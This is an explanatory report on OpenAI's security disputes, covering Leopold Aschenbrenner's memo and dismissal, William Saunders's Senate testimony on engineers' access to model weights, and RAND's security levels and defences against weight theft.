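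## The security memo to the board and its author's dismissal

OpenAI's executives told the board about the 2023 breach. Later that year, Aschenbrenner shared a memo with his own warning about security with some of the directors and received a formal reprimand for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him that the reprimand was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI says that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. The memo, the reprimand and the reasons OpenAI gave him for his dismissal are not public, so most of the detail comes from what he told Patel a few weeks after he left.

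### From the memo to the dismissal

Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he came to OpenAI from the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange of its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) presents that phrase as the memo's wording, but in the interview Aschenbrenner used it to describe his own view, so the memo's wording may have been milder or harsher.

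Aschenbrenner gave the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who, he says, mostly called it helpful. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, summarised this stage as OpenAI not responding, which goes further than Aschenbrenner did. Aschenbrenner complained that leaders would tell him security was their top priority but then decline to spend serious money on it or accept the trade-offs that basic measures required.

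Aschenbrenner said a "major security incident" occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He did not tell Patel what it was, but it worried him enough that he gave the memo to a couple of board members. The Times wrote that he sent it to the board of directors, which sounds like a formal submission to the whole board, but he described sharing it less formally and with fewer people.

He says that within days the company's leaders made it very clear that they were unhappy. The directors had apparently "hassled" them about security. "Apparently" is his word, so he was probably repeating what someone had told him. If this is true, the memo got directors to question the executives, as he had wanted.

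The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the person from HR told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. That remark is hard to judge without the memo. Warning about a foreign government's spies is not a comment on anyone's race, but HR would have had to object if he had proposed keeping Chinese employees away from certain projects, because the law forbids OpenAI to exclude people by nationality. Neither Aschenbrenner's account nor the Times's one-sentence summary of the memo suggests that he proposed this.

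Relations worsened in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and nearly all the staff signed a letter calling on the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, despite what he described as pressure. He thought the directors probably should resign because they had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. Patel suggested that about eight people had not signed. Aschenbrenner said only that there were not many, and that the most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, who both left OpenAI soon afterwards. He also pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments, and asked whether building essential AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments was consistent with OpenAI's mission. By the spring of 2024, the memo was one of several things that could have made managers wary of him.

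Yet the company had promoted him a few months before dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two heads of the Superalignment team, supported the promotion, saying, in effect, that the company was lucky to have him. The promotion probably came after the HR warning, and if so, managers did not at first consider the warning serious. Sutskever's opinion may have counted for less after he took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November.

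Before Aschenbrenner was fired, someone took him aside for a talk with a lawyer, which he says "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how much security artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. The investigators then spoke to a couple of his colleagues before telling him he was fired. They had also gone through all the digital files from his time at OpenAI, which he says is how they found the document they called a leak.

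Aschenbrenner did not say when or why the search began. If investigators searched his files because they already suspected a leak, the lawyer's questions about loyalty look like a digression. If they found the document only after they started searching, something else prompted the search, possibly the memo, his conduct in November, or a leak inquiry that also covered other people. There is some evidence of a wider inquiry. The Information, which broke the news in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for alleged leaking. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had earlier spent time on the safety team. The Information said it was not clear what the two had leaked. It also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, so the first report already suggested a possible political explanation for his firing.

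### The document that OpenAI called a leak

The brainstorming document was separate from the security memo. Aschenbrenner spent a day writing it, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. It covered the preparedness, safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He sent it to three researchers outside OpenAI for comments.

He says he checked the document for sensitive material before sending it and removed the internal version's mention of a future computing cluster. The internal version also linked to internal slides, which outsiders could not open. He shared the text as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, which he cites as evidence that he was not hiding anything. He also says employees sent safety ideas to outside researchers all the time.

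By Aschenbrenner's account, when he and others pressed OpenAI to name the confidential information, the company pointed to a line about "planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness". He answered that the dates were not secret. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, had announced the goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, or by mid-2027. It also said superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Transformer attributed the four-year goal to OpenAI's "Preparedness document", but the Preparedness Framework did not appear until December 2023, about three months after Aschenbrenner wrote his paper.

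His defence on the date is good but incomplete. OpenAI had published a four-year deadline for solving a research problem, which doesn't mean it expected to face the problem in the fifth year. In a footnote to the announcement, the company wrote that it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, and that it had chosen superintelligence as the target because this was harder to control than AGI. If OpenAI was planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, the line's three readers learned something from it that was not in the announcement. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer with his other point, that Altman said such things in public all the time.

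The other half of the line, "not setting timelines for preparedness", has had less attention than the dates. It may mean that OpenAI expected AGI within about four years but had set no dates for having its safety measures ready. That was not in the Superalignment announcement, and a company might well want to keep it private. But the phrase is Aschenbrenner's paraphrase from memory, and it is too short for its meaning to be certain. He may have been criticising OpenAI's plans or describing a plan he favoured.

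Even if the line was confidential, disclosing it did little harm. The three researchers learned nothing from it about how to train a model, and a spy would have been more interested in the cluster and the slides, which they did not receive. An employer may still forbid staff to send out any internal document without approval, however harmless. In that case Aschenbrenner's only defence is that such sharing was normal at OpenAI, and there is little evidence that it was. He told Patel that he had since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues, and that all of them thought the dismissal insane. Zvi took this to mean that several dozen people had confirmed that such conversations were normal at OpenAI. But Aschenbrenner reported only their reaction to the story as he told it, and a colleague who thought he deserved to be dismissed might not have told him so.

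OpenAI also made lesser allegations, including that he had been "unforthcoming" during the investigation because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to, only that he had discussed the ideas with outside researchers. Many employers would consider this the most serious charge, since misleading an investigator is grounds for dismissal whatever the original offence. But he had little to gain from hiding the names, because the company already had the file and Google Docs lists the people with access to it. It is also believable that he had forgotten the details of one day's work from more than six months before.

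The company also objected to how Aschenbrenner engaged on policy. He had told a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. Investigators also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. Companies often restrict who may speak for them on policy, but Aschenbrenner says he was giving his own opinion about the future, which he published at length two months after his dismissal.

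Fortune wrote in July 2024, citing The Information, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists. His own account does not mention journalists, and neither did OpenAI's statement to the Times. The difference matters because sending a draft to three researchers for comment is a much milder offence than passing company information to the press.

### OpenAI's answer, and three explanations

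More than a week after the interview appeared, Zvi noted that he had seen no denial of Aschenbrenner's account from OpenAI. One came on 4 July, when its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to the text in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. She also said the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

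The two sides seem to contradict each other flatly, but whether they do depends on what each meant by the memo "leading to" the dismissal. The phrase has at least three possible meanings, which differ in what would have happened if Aschenbrenner had done only one of the two things OpenAI objected to.

| Explanation | If he had not taken the memo to directors | If he had not shared the brainstorming document |
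|---|---|---|
| The memo caused the dismissal, and the leak was a pretext | He keeps his job | OpenAI finds another reason to dismiss him |
| The warning over the memo turned a second warning into a dismissal | He gets a warning | He keeps his job |
| The leak was enough by itself | OpenAI dismisses him anyway | He keeps his job |

Zvi favoured the explanation that the leak was a pretext, arguing that if a search of everything Aschenbrenner had written at OpenAI turned up nothing worse than the brainstorming document, the company had been looking for an excuse. The lawyer's questions about loyalty fit that explanation, but they fit a dispute over the events of November 2023 at least as well as one over the memo. The Times reported that Aschenbrenner himself called the dismissal politically motivated. The leak could therefore have been a pretext even if the memo was not the real cause. The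 timing also makes the memo a less likely cause, because several months seem to have passed between the HR warning and the dismissal, and OpenAI probably promoted him during that time.

Aschenbrenner's own claim is closest to the idea that the earlier warning led OpenAI to fire him rather than warn him again. He told Patel that someone at OpenAI had said "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. When Patel asked whether that meant sharing it with the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for it, and he repeated the correction a few minutes later. Many employers give a warning for a first offence and dismiss for a second. On this account, the memo determined his punishment but did not prompt OpenAI to investigate him. Much of the coverage lost this distinction. Transformer reported in its headline that he was fired for raising security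 concerns to the board, and Goldman wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the memo the real reason.

OpenAI's statement most naturally means that the leak alone was enough to get Aschenbrenner fired. Izmailov's case gives this some support, since OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking at the same time and nothing public connects him with a security memo. But Izmailov may have done something more serious than share a draft. OpenAI later fired three other safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), though that phrase alone does not show that their cases were like Aschenbrenner's. The document also seems to have given away little, at least as Aschenbrenner describes it, which weakens the leak explanation. If he is right that colleagues routinely did the same, a leak of that kind would not normally have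 got anyone fired.

Bourgeois said that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his separation. If OpenAI believed it had warned him for how he raised his concerns, and not for having them, the company could say this honestly even if the warning later counted against him. Her statement would then be compatible with the words he says he heard. It would not be false, but it would be misleading, because most readers would take it to mean that the memo played no part.

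He may also have quoted those words correctly even if the leak alone was enough for OpenAI to dismiss him. The person who spoke to him, whom he did not identify, may have explained a harsh decision badly or may not have been the one who made it. But if the remark accurately described the company's reasons, OpenAI would not have dismissed him without the earlier warning.

The explanation that OpenAI treated the leak as a second offence fits the public evidence best. It accounts for the severe punishment of a trivial leak, and it does not require either side to have lied. The case for it is modest, however, because only Aschenbrenner has reported the remark it depends on, and he had good reason to be angry with the company.

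OpenAI's own files could probably settle the question. The written warning would show when Aschenbrenner received it and for what offence, which might be his approach to the directors, as he says, or something else, such as the memo's tone. Any note of the decision to dismiss him written before the final meeting would show whether the warning was a factor. The instruction that opened the investigation would show whether a suspected leak had prompted it. The files of other employees who sent documents to outside researchers without permission would be the most useful. OpenAI's explanation would be believable if it had dismissed people for that as a first offence, but Aschenbrenner's would be much stronger if the company had only warned them or taken no action. Companies do not normally release such papers unless a court orders them to, and even then they can often withhold a lawyer's notes.

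### Whether he should have gone to the directors

Defending the company's position, Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that he had gone outside the regular chain of command. A fuller defense might add that Aschenbrenner had already shown the memo to people in the leadership, who had taken it well. They had had only a few weeks to act on it before the incident, and the people responsible for security are busy in the days after one. It might also argue that directors who hear from only one employee may not learn about the costs, the work already under way or the reasons for putting one fix before another. Finally, a memo about weak security may describe the weaknesses, in which case every further copy carries some risk.

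The brainstorming document strengthens this case. Aschenbrenner twice decided for himself who should read an internal paper, and the second time the readers did not work for OpenAI. He believed that foreign spies were after the company's secrets, and a company that shared his belief would want to tighten and enforce its rules on what staff could send out. His defense also relied on OpenAI's loose customs, although he thought its security was far too loose.

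But directors are insiders with a duty to keep the company's secrets, so giving them a memo carries little risk. The board also could not oversee the executives properly if everything it knew came from them. Three of its six members that autumn, including Altman, were executives, so checking on management fell mainly to the other three. Aschenbrenner had also tried the ordinary route first. Patel said that HR seemed to regard the board as an opponent, and suggested that OpenAI had treated the memo as part of the leak. Aschenbrenner corrected the second point, since the leak allegation concerned only the brainstorming document.

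The company's argument would justify a manager asking Aschenbrenner to tell the leadership before he wrote to directors again, or to let the head of security add a reply to the memo. An official warning is much harder to defend, because any colleague who heard of it would learn that telling a director about a security problem could damage a career. The argument would be stronger if he had ignored a written rule about how staff should bring such matters to the board, but neither side has mentioned one. Even a complete defence of the warning, the first mark on his record, would not show that his later dismissal was fair.

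Zvi left readers to decide whether to describe Aschenbrenner as having gone outside the chain of command or as having been "fired for whistleblowing under false pretenses". He plainly preferred the second description, but reminded them that they had heard only Aschenbrenner's account and could not know what it left out.

People's opinions of Aschenbrenner at OpenAI help explain how the quarrel became so bitter. Goldman interviewed more than a dozen of his friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and other people in the industry, and many spoke of him with both admiration and wariness. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, praised his readiness to act. Aaronson had proposed watermarking ChatGPT's output so that people could tell it from human writing, but the idea had stalled until Aschenbrenner offered to take responsibility for pushing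 it through.

Others were more critical of this forcefulness. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was alarmingly willing to be "astringent" in meetings and to anger his superiors. A former employee who had heard him speak at an all-hands meeting called him "a bit abrasive". Aschenbrenner declined to comment for Goldman's article, but he had already conceded to Patel that he had ruffled some feathers, had probably been annoying about security at times and could have been more politically savvy. He also thought it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to say openly that it was parting with him because they no longer agreed about the company's direction.

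These recollections come from the autumn of 2025, when Aschenbrenner was running a hedge fund worth more than $1.5 billion, and envy or friendship may have influenced them. They make it easy to believe that managers disliked how he raised his concerns, but also that managers disliked him and were glad of a reason to dismiss him, so they do little to show which explanation is right.

### One security incident or two

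In June 2024, Aschenbrenner told Patel about a "major security incident". A month later, the Times reported the 2023 breach and wrote that he had alluded to it on a podcast. The dates make it unlikely that he and the Times were describing the same event.

Much depends on exactly when he joined OpenAI, which neither he nor the company has stated. He had joined by 5 July 2023, when the Superalignment announcement listed him as a contributor. In a March 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he estimated that OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on how to control more capable systems, had about seven people. He wrote about the team as an outsider would, which suggests that he had not yet joined, but this is weak evidence because employees sometimes write about their own company this way.

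His equity gives a better clue to when he started. He told Patel that OpenAI dismissed him "right before my cliff", the date on which a new employee first becomes entitled to any of the shares in their contract. In Silicon Valley, the cliff usually falls one year after the first day of work. If his did, and he had not reached it in April 2024, he cannot have started before April 2023. "Right before" suggests that he was only days or weeks away from it, so he probably started in April or May. Goldman's description of his time at OpenAI as a "controversial year" is consistent with this. A start in the second half of April or in May would also fit Bourgeois's statement to the Times that the company had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined.

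If he started in the spring of 2023, the Times is right that he wrote the memo after the early-2023 breach. But by his own account, he wrote it a few weeks before the incident that prompted him to go to the board. If these dates are right, there were two incidents. The later one would have happened no earlier than about May 2023 and, since he dated the memo to 2023 and the incident to a few weeks afterwards, no later than about January 2024.

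If the incident was the early-2023 breach, he would have had to join OpenAI and write the memo before the hacker got in, so he would have started work by about January 2023. Starting then, he would have passed a one-year cliff in January 2024, three months before his dismissal. A shorter cliff would fit even less well, because he would have had to join even later to still be waiting for it when he was dismissed. Bourgeois would also have had to be wrong about whether he was at the company when it dealt with the breach, which OpenAI could easily check.

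He may instead have misremembered the order of events, as people can after a year. Perhaps he joined in the spring, heard about the breach from colleagues and wrote the memo because of it. But he told Patel that the incident prompted him to approach directors with a memo he had already written and shown to others, and a person who acted because of an event is less likely to misremember when it happened. "Incident" may also have meant a later consequence of the same break-in, such as the discovery that the hacker had taken more than the company first thought. There is no evidence for that, but it would reconcile most of the statements.

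Patel's transcript contains a small clue. The words "major security incident" now have a footnote explaining that the transcript used to link to something other than the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote identifies neither the linked item nor the correct incident. If the link was to a news story about the 2023 breach, the correction would almost rule out that breach as the incident he meant, but the linked item may have concerned something else.

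Bourgeois said that OpenAI disagreed with Aschenbrenner's characterisations of its security, "notably this incident", which it had addressed before he arrived. Because her reply came after a story about the early-2023 breach, it implied that he was describing something he had not witnessed. But there may have been two incidents. If he meant the later one, she was answering a claim he had not made, and OpenAI has said nothing in public about the incident that alarmed him. She may have done this in good faith, since the Times had already connected his remarks with the breach. Readers of some reprints could not have noticed the problem. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), for example, left out the sentence about when he joined.

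A second major incident within a year would matter more than the dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but he is the only person who has spoken of it. He gave no date, did not say whether anyone took anything, and used his own judgement in calling it "major". An accidental exposure or a failed intrusion might have seemed major to him because he had just written a memo about spies. The date on his HR warning would be the simplest check, because he says that the incident made him approach the board and that the reaction came within days.

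## Saunders's testimony on access to model weights

Aschenbrenner's memo was about foreign spies, but William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, described a risk from OpenAI's own engineers. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, he said that OpenAI had, for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities that "would have allowed" him "or hundreds of other engineers" to "bypass access controls" and steal its most advanced systems, "including GPT-4". He gave the matter only one sentence and left most of the details unspecified.

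### One sentence under oath

Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced Saunders at the hearing as someone who had spent three years at OpenAI and resigned in February 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). The "long periods" must therefore fall between about early 2021 and that month. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it can have been at risk for at most eighteen months of his time there. Within those limits, "long" could mean several weeks or more than a year. The plural "periods" suggests that flaws came and went, in which case somebody presumably fixed at least some of them. Saunders did not say whether he had found a flaw himself, heard about one from a colleague or read about it after it was fixed.

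"Hundreds" means at least two hundred people, about a quarter of the roughly 770 who worked at OpenAI in November 2023. When Saunders read his statement aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers", according to Hendrix. That would widen the group to include people in non-technical jobs. But he changed other small words too, and the transcript contains errors, such as "GPT-01" for OpenAI's o1 model, so the different wording is weak evidence that he meant a wider group.

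The figure covers everyone who could have used the flaws, including people who had never heard of them. It matters because a thief needs only one of these people. RAND warns that a recruiter for an intelligence agency can pose as somebody who shares an employee's beliefs, so even a well-meaning engineer might help without knowing who the recruiter works for. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of recruiting any given engineer or taking over the engineer's account. The chance of at least one success in a year is then about 3 per cent if 30 engineers can get at the weights, and about 26 per cent if 300 can.

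Saunders's phrase "would have allowed" describes an opportunity for theft, not an actual theft, and he did not say whether a thief would have been caught. Someone who bypasses a permission check may still leave a record in a log or trigger an alarm when the file starts being transferred out of the company's network.

The words "bypass access controls" mean that OpenAI had rules against what Saunders described, so he was not saying that the company had given hundreds of people permission to copy GPT-4. But an engineer might well call a wrongly set permission a vulnerability, so Saunders could have meant anything from a software bug to a storage folder that was open to too many people.

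Saunders never used the word "weights", but GPT-4 cannot answer a question without them, so stealing the system has to mean copying them. He also said at the hearing that OpenAI would have to "nail security" for its more dangerous future models so that nobody could steal them and use them to cause harm before the company knew what they could do. This supports the same reading, because a thief would need the weights to use a model.

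Saunders testified under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. This is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it does not show how he knew what he described.

Hendrix records no question about the vulnerabilities from any senator, although Blumenthal questioned Saunders several times on related subjects. Helen Toner, who was on the same panel, had sat on OpenAI's board for most of the period, but nobody asked her whether the directors had heard of such flaws. Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for this one lists only the four prepared testimonies. Saunders does not seem to have named a flaw in public since. He may have had good reasons, since the details might have helped an attacker if similar flaws remained, and the open letter he attached to his testimony accepts that critics should not release confidential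 information unnecessarily.

Saunders did suggest why a flaw might stay open. Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded safety work or speed, and Saunders replied that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that would make extra work for researchers or slow them down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders in general "can't sacrifice velocity for security", AsiaOne reported. His comment lends some support to Saunders's account of OpenAI's priorities, though DePue was not writing about any particular flaw or about the years Saunders described.

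Saunders worried more about the theft of advanced future systems than about the theft of GPT-4. He mentioned GPT-4 right after saying that artificial general intelligence will be a valuable target for foreign adversaries, and he seems to have offered it as evidence of the company's habits. Later in the hearing, he said he feared that a foreign government would steal an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, leaving the two countries in a standoff, each afraid of the other using it. Aschenbrenner also thought the loss of GPT-4 itself would not matter much.

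### Running a model without copying it

Most technical staff at an AI company use its models constantly. Product engineers build features on them, testers look for mistakes, and safety researchers such as Saunders study how they respond. None of this work requires access to the file of weights. An engineer sends a question to a program on the company's servers, which loads the weights into memory, computes an answer and sends back text. The program has its own account with permission to read the file, so the engineer only needs permission to send it questions.

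Some researchers need to do more than ask a model questions. They may want to fine-tune it, which changes its weights, or measure what happens inside it as it runs. But they can write instructions for a program that does the work where the weights are stored and saves the new version in the same protected storage. RAND calls the software that makes this possible a copy-resistant interface, and judged that most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. Those who do need that access are mainly the few people who maintain the storage and move models between data centres.

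The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have authorised access to model weights. Some insisted that a company cannot keep its weights secure unless it cuts that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Good interfaces ease some of this disagreement, because a researcher who can do the work through an interface gives up little by losing direct access.

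Saunders was talking about people who could have accessed the weights without permission, whereas the experts were arguing over how many people should have permission. Keeping the list of authorized people short is still worthwhile, but it gives little protection if a flaw lets in three hundred others.

In a research laboratory, permission to run a model can easily become permission to copy it. People start new experiments every day, and the simplest way to set one up is to run it under the researcher's own account. If the experiment has to read the weights, the researcher can then read them too. Administrators also tend to give access to whole groups, so anyone who joins later gets it as well. Training creates more copies to protect, because the software saves snapshots of the weights at intervals and each late snapshot is a working model. People also forget to withdraw permissions, so an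 engineer who needed the weights for a week may still be able to open them a year later.

Saunders's figure fits a permissions mistake rather well. A badly set group permission exposes a file to everyone in the group at once, whereas a subtle bug tends to be useful only to the few people who understand that software. However, nothing he said confirms that this happened, and a bug in a tool that all the engineers used could have had the same effect.

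The remedies are mostly routine. A company can give every automated job an account separate from its author's, make permissions expire, keep a list of all copies of the weights and require a second person to approve any direct access to them. Each of these measures slows researchers somewhat, which conflicts with the "research velocity" that Saunders complained of.

### How long a copy takes to leave

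A thief who can open the file of model weights must still get a copy out of the company. Because the file is large, this is slow if the company has limited the flow of outgoing data.

GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, is a convenient example because the company published its size: 175 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. A computer commonly stores each one in two bytes, so the whole file takes up 350 gigabytes. There are eight bits in a byte, and network speeds are in bits per second, so the time needed is

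time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ bits per second.

The file is 2.8 trillion bits. Transferring it out would take about 47 minutes at one gigabit per second, a speed that many office networks reach, and about 32 days at one megabit per second.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but RAND cites an estimate in the terabytes. A two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to transfer at the higher speed and six months at the lower one. If the company also keeps a version compressed to one byte per weight, as engineers often do to make a model cheaper to run, the file size and both times would halve.

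A cap on outgoing data therefore makes a theft take weeks, when it could otherwise be over before anyone checks. The cap need not hamper a service that sends only text. If a model writes 100 tokens a second for each user, at about four bytes per token, one megabit per second is enough for roughly 300 users at once. Pictures and sound need far more bandwidth, as do researchers who move whole models between data centres.

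This may be why RAND found the experts in what it calls a heated debate over limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. A cap only slows theft, so somebody also has to monitor the traffic. Nor does it stop a person from walking out with a storage device, which is one reason RAND advises that the best-protected sites ban devices near the weights.

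Saunders did not say whether OpenAI limited or monitored its outgoing data in those years. If it did neither, an engineer who got past the file permissions could have copied out a GPT-3-sized model in under an hour. With either control in place, the engineer might have failed to remove the file or been caught partway, and "steal" would be too strong a word for what the vulnerabilities allowed.

### Five levels of security

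RAND's 2024 study, published after Saunders had left OpenAI, defines five security levels that can be used to judge a description like his. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker in the study. Each level also requires all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds | Could Saunders's description be true of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
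| SL1 | Amateurs | Access rules and logs for sensitive files; sign-in with more than a password | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies | Yes |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces; approval by several people; two independent layers of security | No |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four layers | No |
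| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except for models in public use; eight layers | No |

If Saunders is right, OpenAI was below SL3 during the periods he referred to. SL3 is the first level that should stop a disgruntled employee, and he described hundreds of employees whom OpenAI's controls would not have stopped.

The length of the periods matters as much as the number of people. RAND defines the levels by what a system can "likely" thwart, so one brief flaw would not prove that a company had missed SL3. But SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, so that a single mistake does not expose the weights, and for continual testing by outsiders who also pose as a malicious employee. A company that did both properly should not have left hundreds of people able to exploit the same vulnerability for long.

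RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 covers, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. OpenAI could therefore have met every SL2 requirement, including encrypted weights, logs of sensitive actions and regular outside reviews, and still have been vulnerable to its own engineers in the way Saunders described. He gave no evidence that OpenAI had met them, but his testimony also doesn't show that it was careless about ordinary hackers.

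OpenAI was not necessarily worse than its competitors. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, though the speaker admitted that no company says this publicly. The talk came after RAND's study, so if the estimate is roughly right, a laboratory below SL3 in 2022 or 2023 would have been typical. Saunders told the senators that the pressure to move fast affected the whole industry.

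The scale is an imperfect measure of a company's security. RAND presents the lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a formal standard, and a company might reach the same protection by other means. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they differed over the details of SL3 and disagreed more about the top two levels. A few thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would stop a determined great power.

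Later work has extended the scale without changing the boundary between SL2 and SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security levels", and added a matching set for algorithmic secrets. They write that a company may reasonably aim for different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. The new set also first covers insiders at its third level.

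*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into a detailed standard. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The first version of the standard concentrates on what a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Saunders described a much simpler problem, which a company could have tackled with better permissions and a few more approvals.

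### What OpenAI has said about its weights

OpenAI does not seem to have replied directly to Saunders's claim. The Decoder's report on the hearing, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, quotes the claim, but the only OpenAI response it includes defends the safety testing of a different model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had been more willing to answer Aschenbrenner in July, although his warning about foreign agents inside the company, as The Star reported it, was similar to what Saunders said under oath ten weeks later.

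OpenAI's lack of a reply is weak evidence that Saunders's claim was true. To deny it, the company might have had to discuss its old flaws in public, which few security teams would recommend. It may also have felt little pressure to respond, since the senators had not pursued the point and much of the interest in his testimony was in his prediction that artificial general intelligence might be three years away.

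In June 2024, four months after Saunders left, OpenAI published a more general statement describing its research computer systems. It said that access to stored research weights required approval from more than one person, and that the research network could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Approval by several people is one of RAND's SL3 measures, and a list of permitted destinations would make it harder to get a stolen file out. If both measures worked as described, OpenAI had by then addressed much of what worried Saunders. But the statement is written in the present tense, so it does not show what protections were in place in 2022 or 2023.

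OpenAI's 2025 system cards, or safety reports, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 again described how it protects model weights, listing access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and controls on outgoing data. In November 2026, the company responded to complaints that anyone with access to its code could see too much of it. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI said its monorepo, the single repository that holds most of its code, does not contain the model weights. The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

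The statement about the monorepo is plausible and was probably true in 2023 as well, but it hardly addresses Saunders's claim. Programmers use a code repository to track changes to text files, and a file of several terabytes would be very awkward to keep in one, so companies normally put weights in bulk storage instead. The flaws Saunders described would therefore have been in the rules around that storage or in the programs with permission to read from it, and a company can have those flaws even if its code repository contains no weights.

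Saunders's factual claims and OpenAI's do not contradict each other. Saunders described vulnerabilities that existed at some point before February 2024, and OpenAI has described protections that it had in June 2024 and later. OpenAI has not said that no such vulnerabilities existed while he worked there, or that they affected far fewer people, either of which would contradict him. They do disagree about priorities. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI claimed to take security seriously but did not make it a priority, while the company says that it spent heavily on security. Both can be true of a company that spends a lot on security but drops any measure that would slow its researchers.

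Other employees' accounts give Saunders some support. According to AsiaOne, staff complained to OpenAI's leaders for years about internal vulnerabilities. However, the five sources gave details mostly about code and research documents, not weights. The sources are anonymous, so Saunders could be one of them, and their account may not be fully independent of his.

Saunders's claim that vulnerabilities existed is credible. He worked with the models, he risked prosecution if he lied, and the kind of mistake he described is common in fast-growing companies. It is less certain how many people could have exploited the vulnerabilities, and for how long. Saunders could find out what his own account could open, but to say the same of hundreds of colleagues, he had to know their permissions or assume they matched his. He was an alignment researcher, not a member of the security team, so he may also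 have had to rely on others to learn when a flaw appeared and when it was fixed. OpenAI's security staff should have those dates in their repair records.

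## How much any one employee could see

Saunders's claim was about model weights, which few people at OpenAI needed to open. Code and research notes are harder to restrict because engineers read them every day. Five people told Reuters in 2026 that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. A security test and a criminal case from the same year give their account some support, but both concern OpenAI long after Aschenbrenner and Saunders had left.

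### Open sharing and need-to-know limits

A research company works faster when its staff can read one another's work. Researchers can avoid repeating a colleague's failed experiment, and an engineer who finds a fault in a shared program can find and fix every other program that uses it. Much of the benefit is unplanned, because nobody can predict which team will need another team's technique.

A monorepo suits this way of working, and large software companies such as Google have long used one. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains the drawback, which is that a monorepo does not isolate projects from each other as separate repositories do. On GitHub, permission to read covers a whole repository, so anyone who can read one folder can read them all. A company can require a colleague's approval before anyone changes the training code, but that rule does not stop people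 from reading or copying it.

Under a need-to-know rule, the company gives each person only the files their work requires. This does little to prevent a break-in, but it limits what a thief can take. Suppose a laboratory has 300 engineers and 20 secret projects, and each engineer works on two. One stolen account exposes all 20 projects if everyone can read everything, but only two if access is strictly limited. A thief who wants all 20 must then get into at least ten accounts. If the thief has a 20 per cent chance of being caught at each one, the chance of getting into all ten undetected is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

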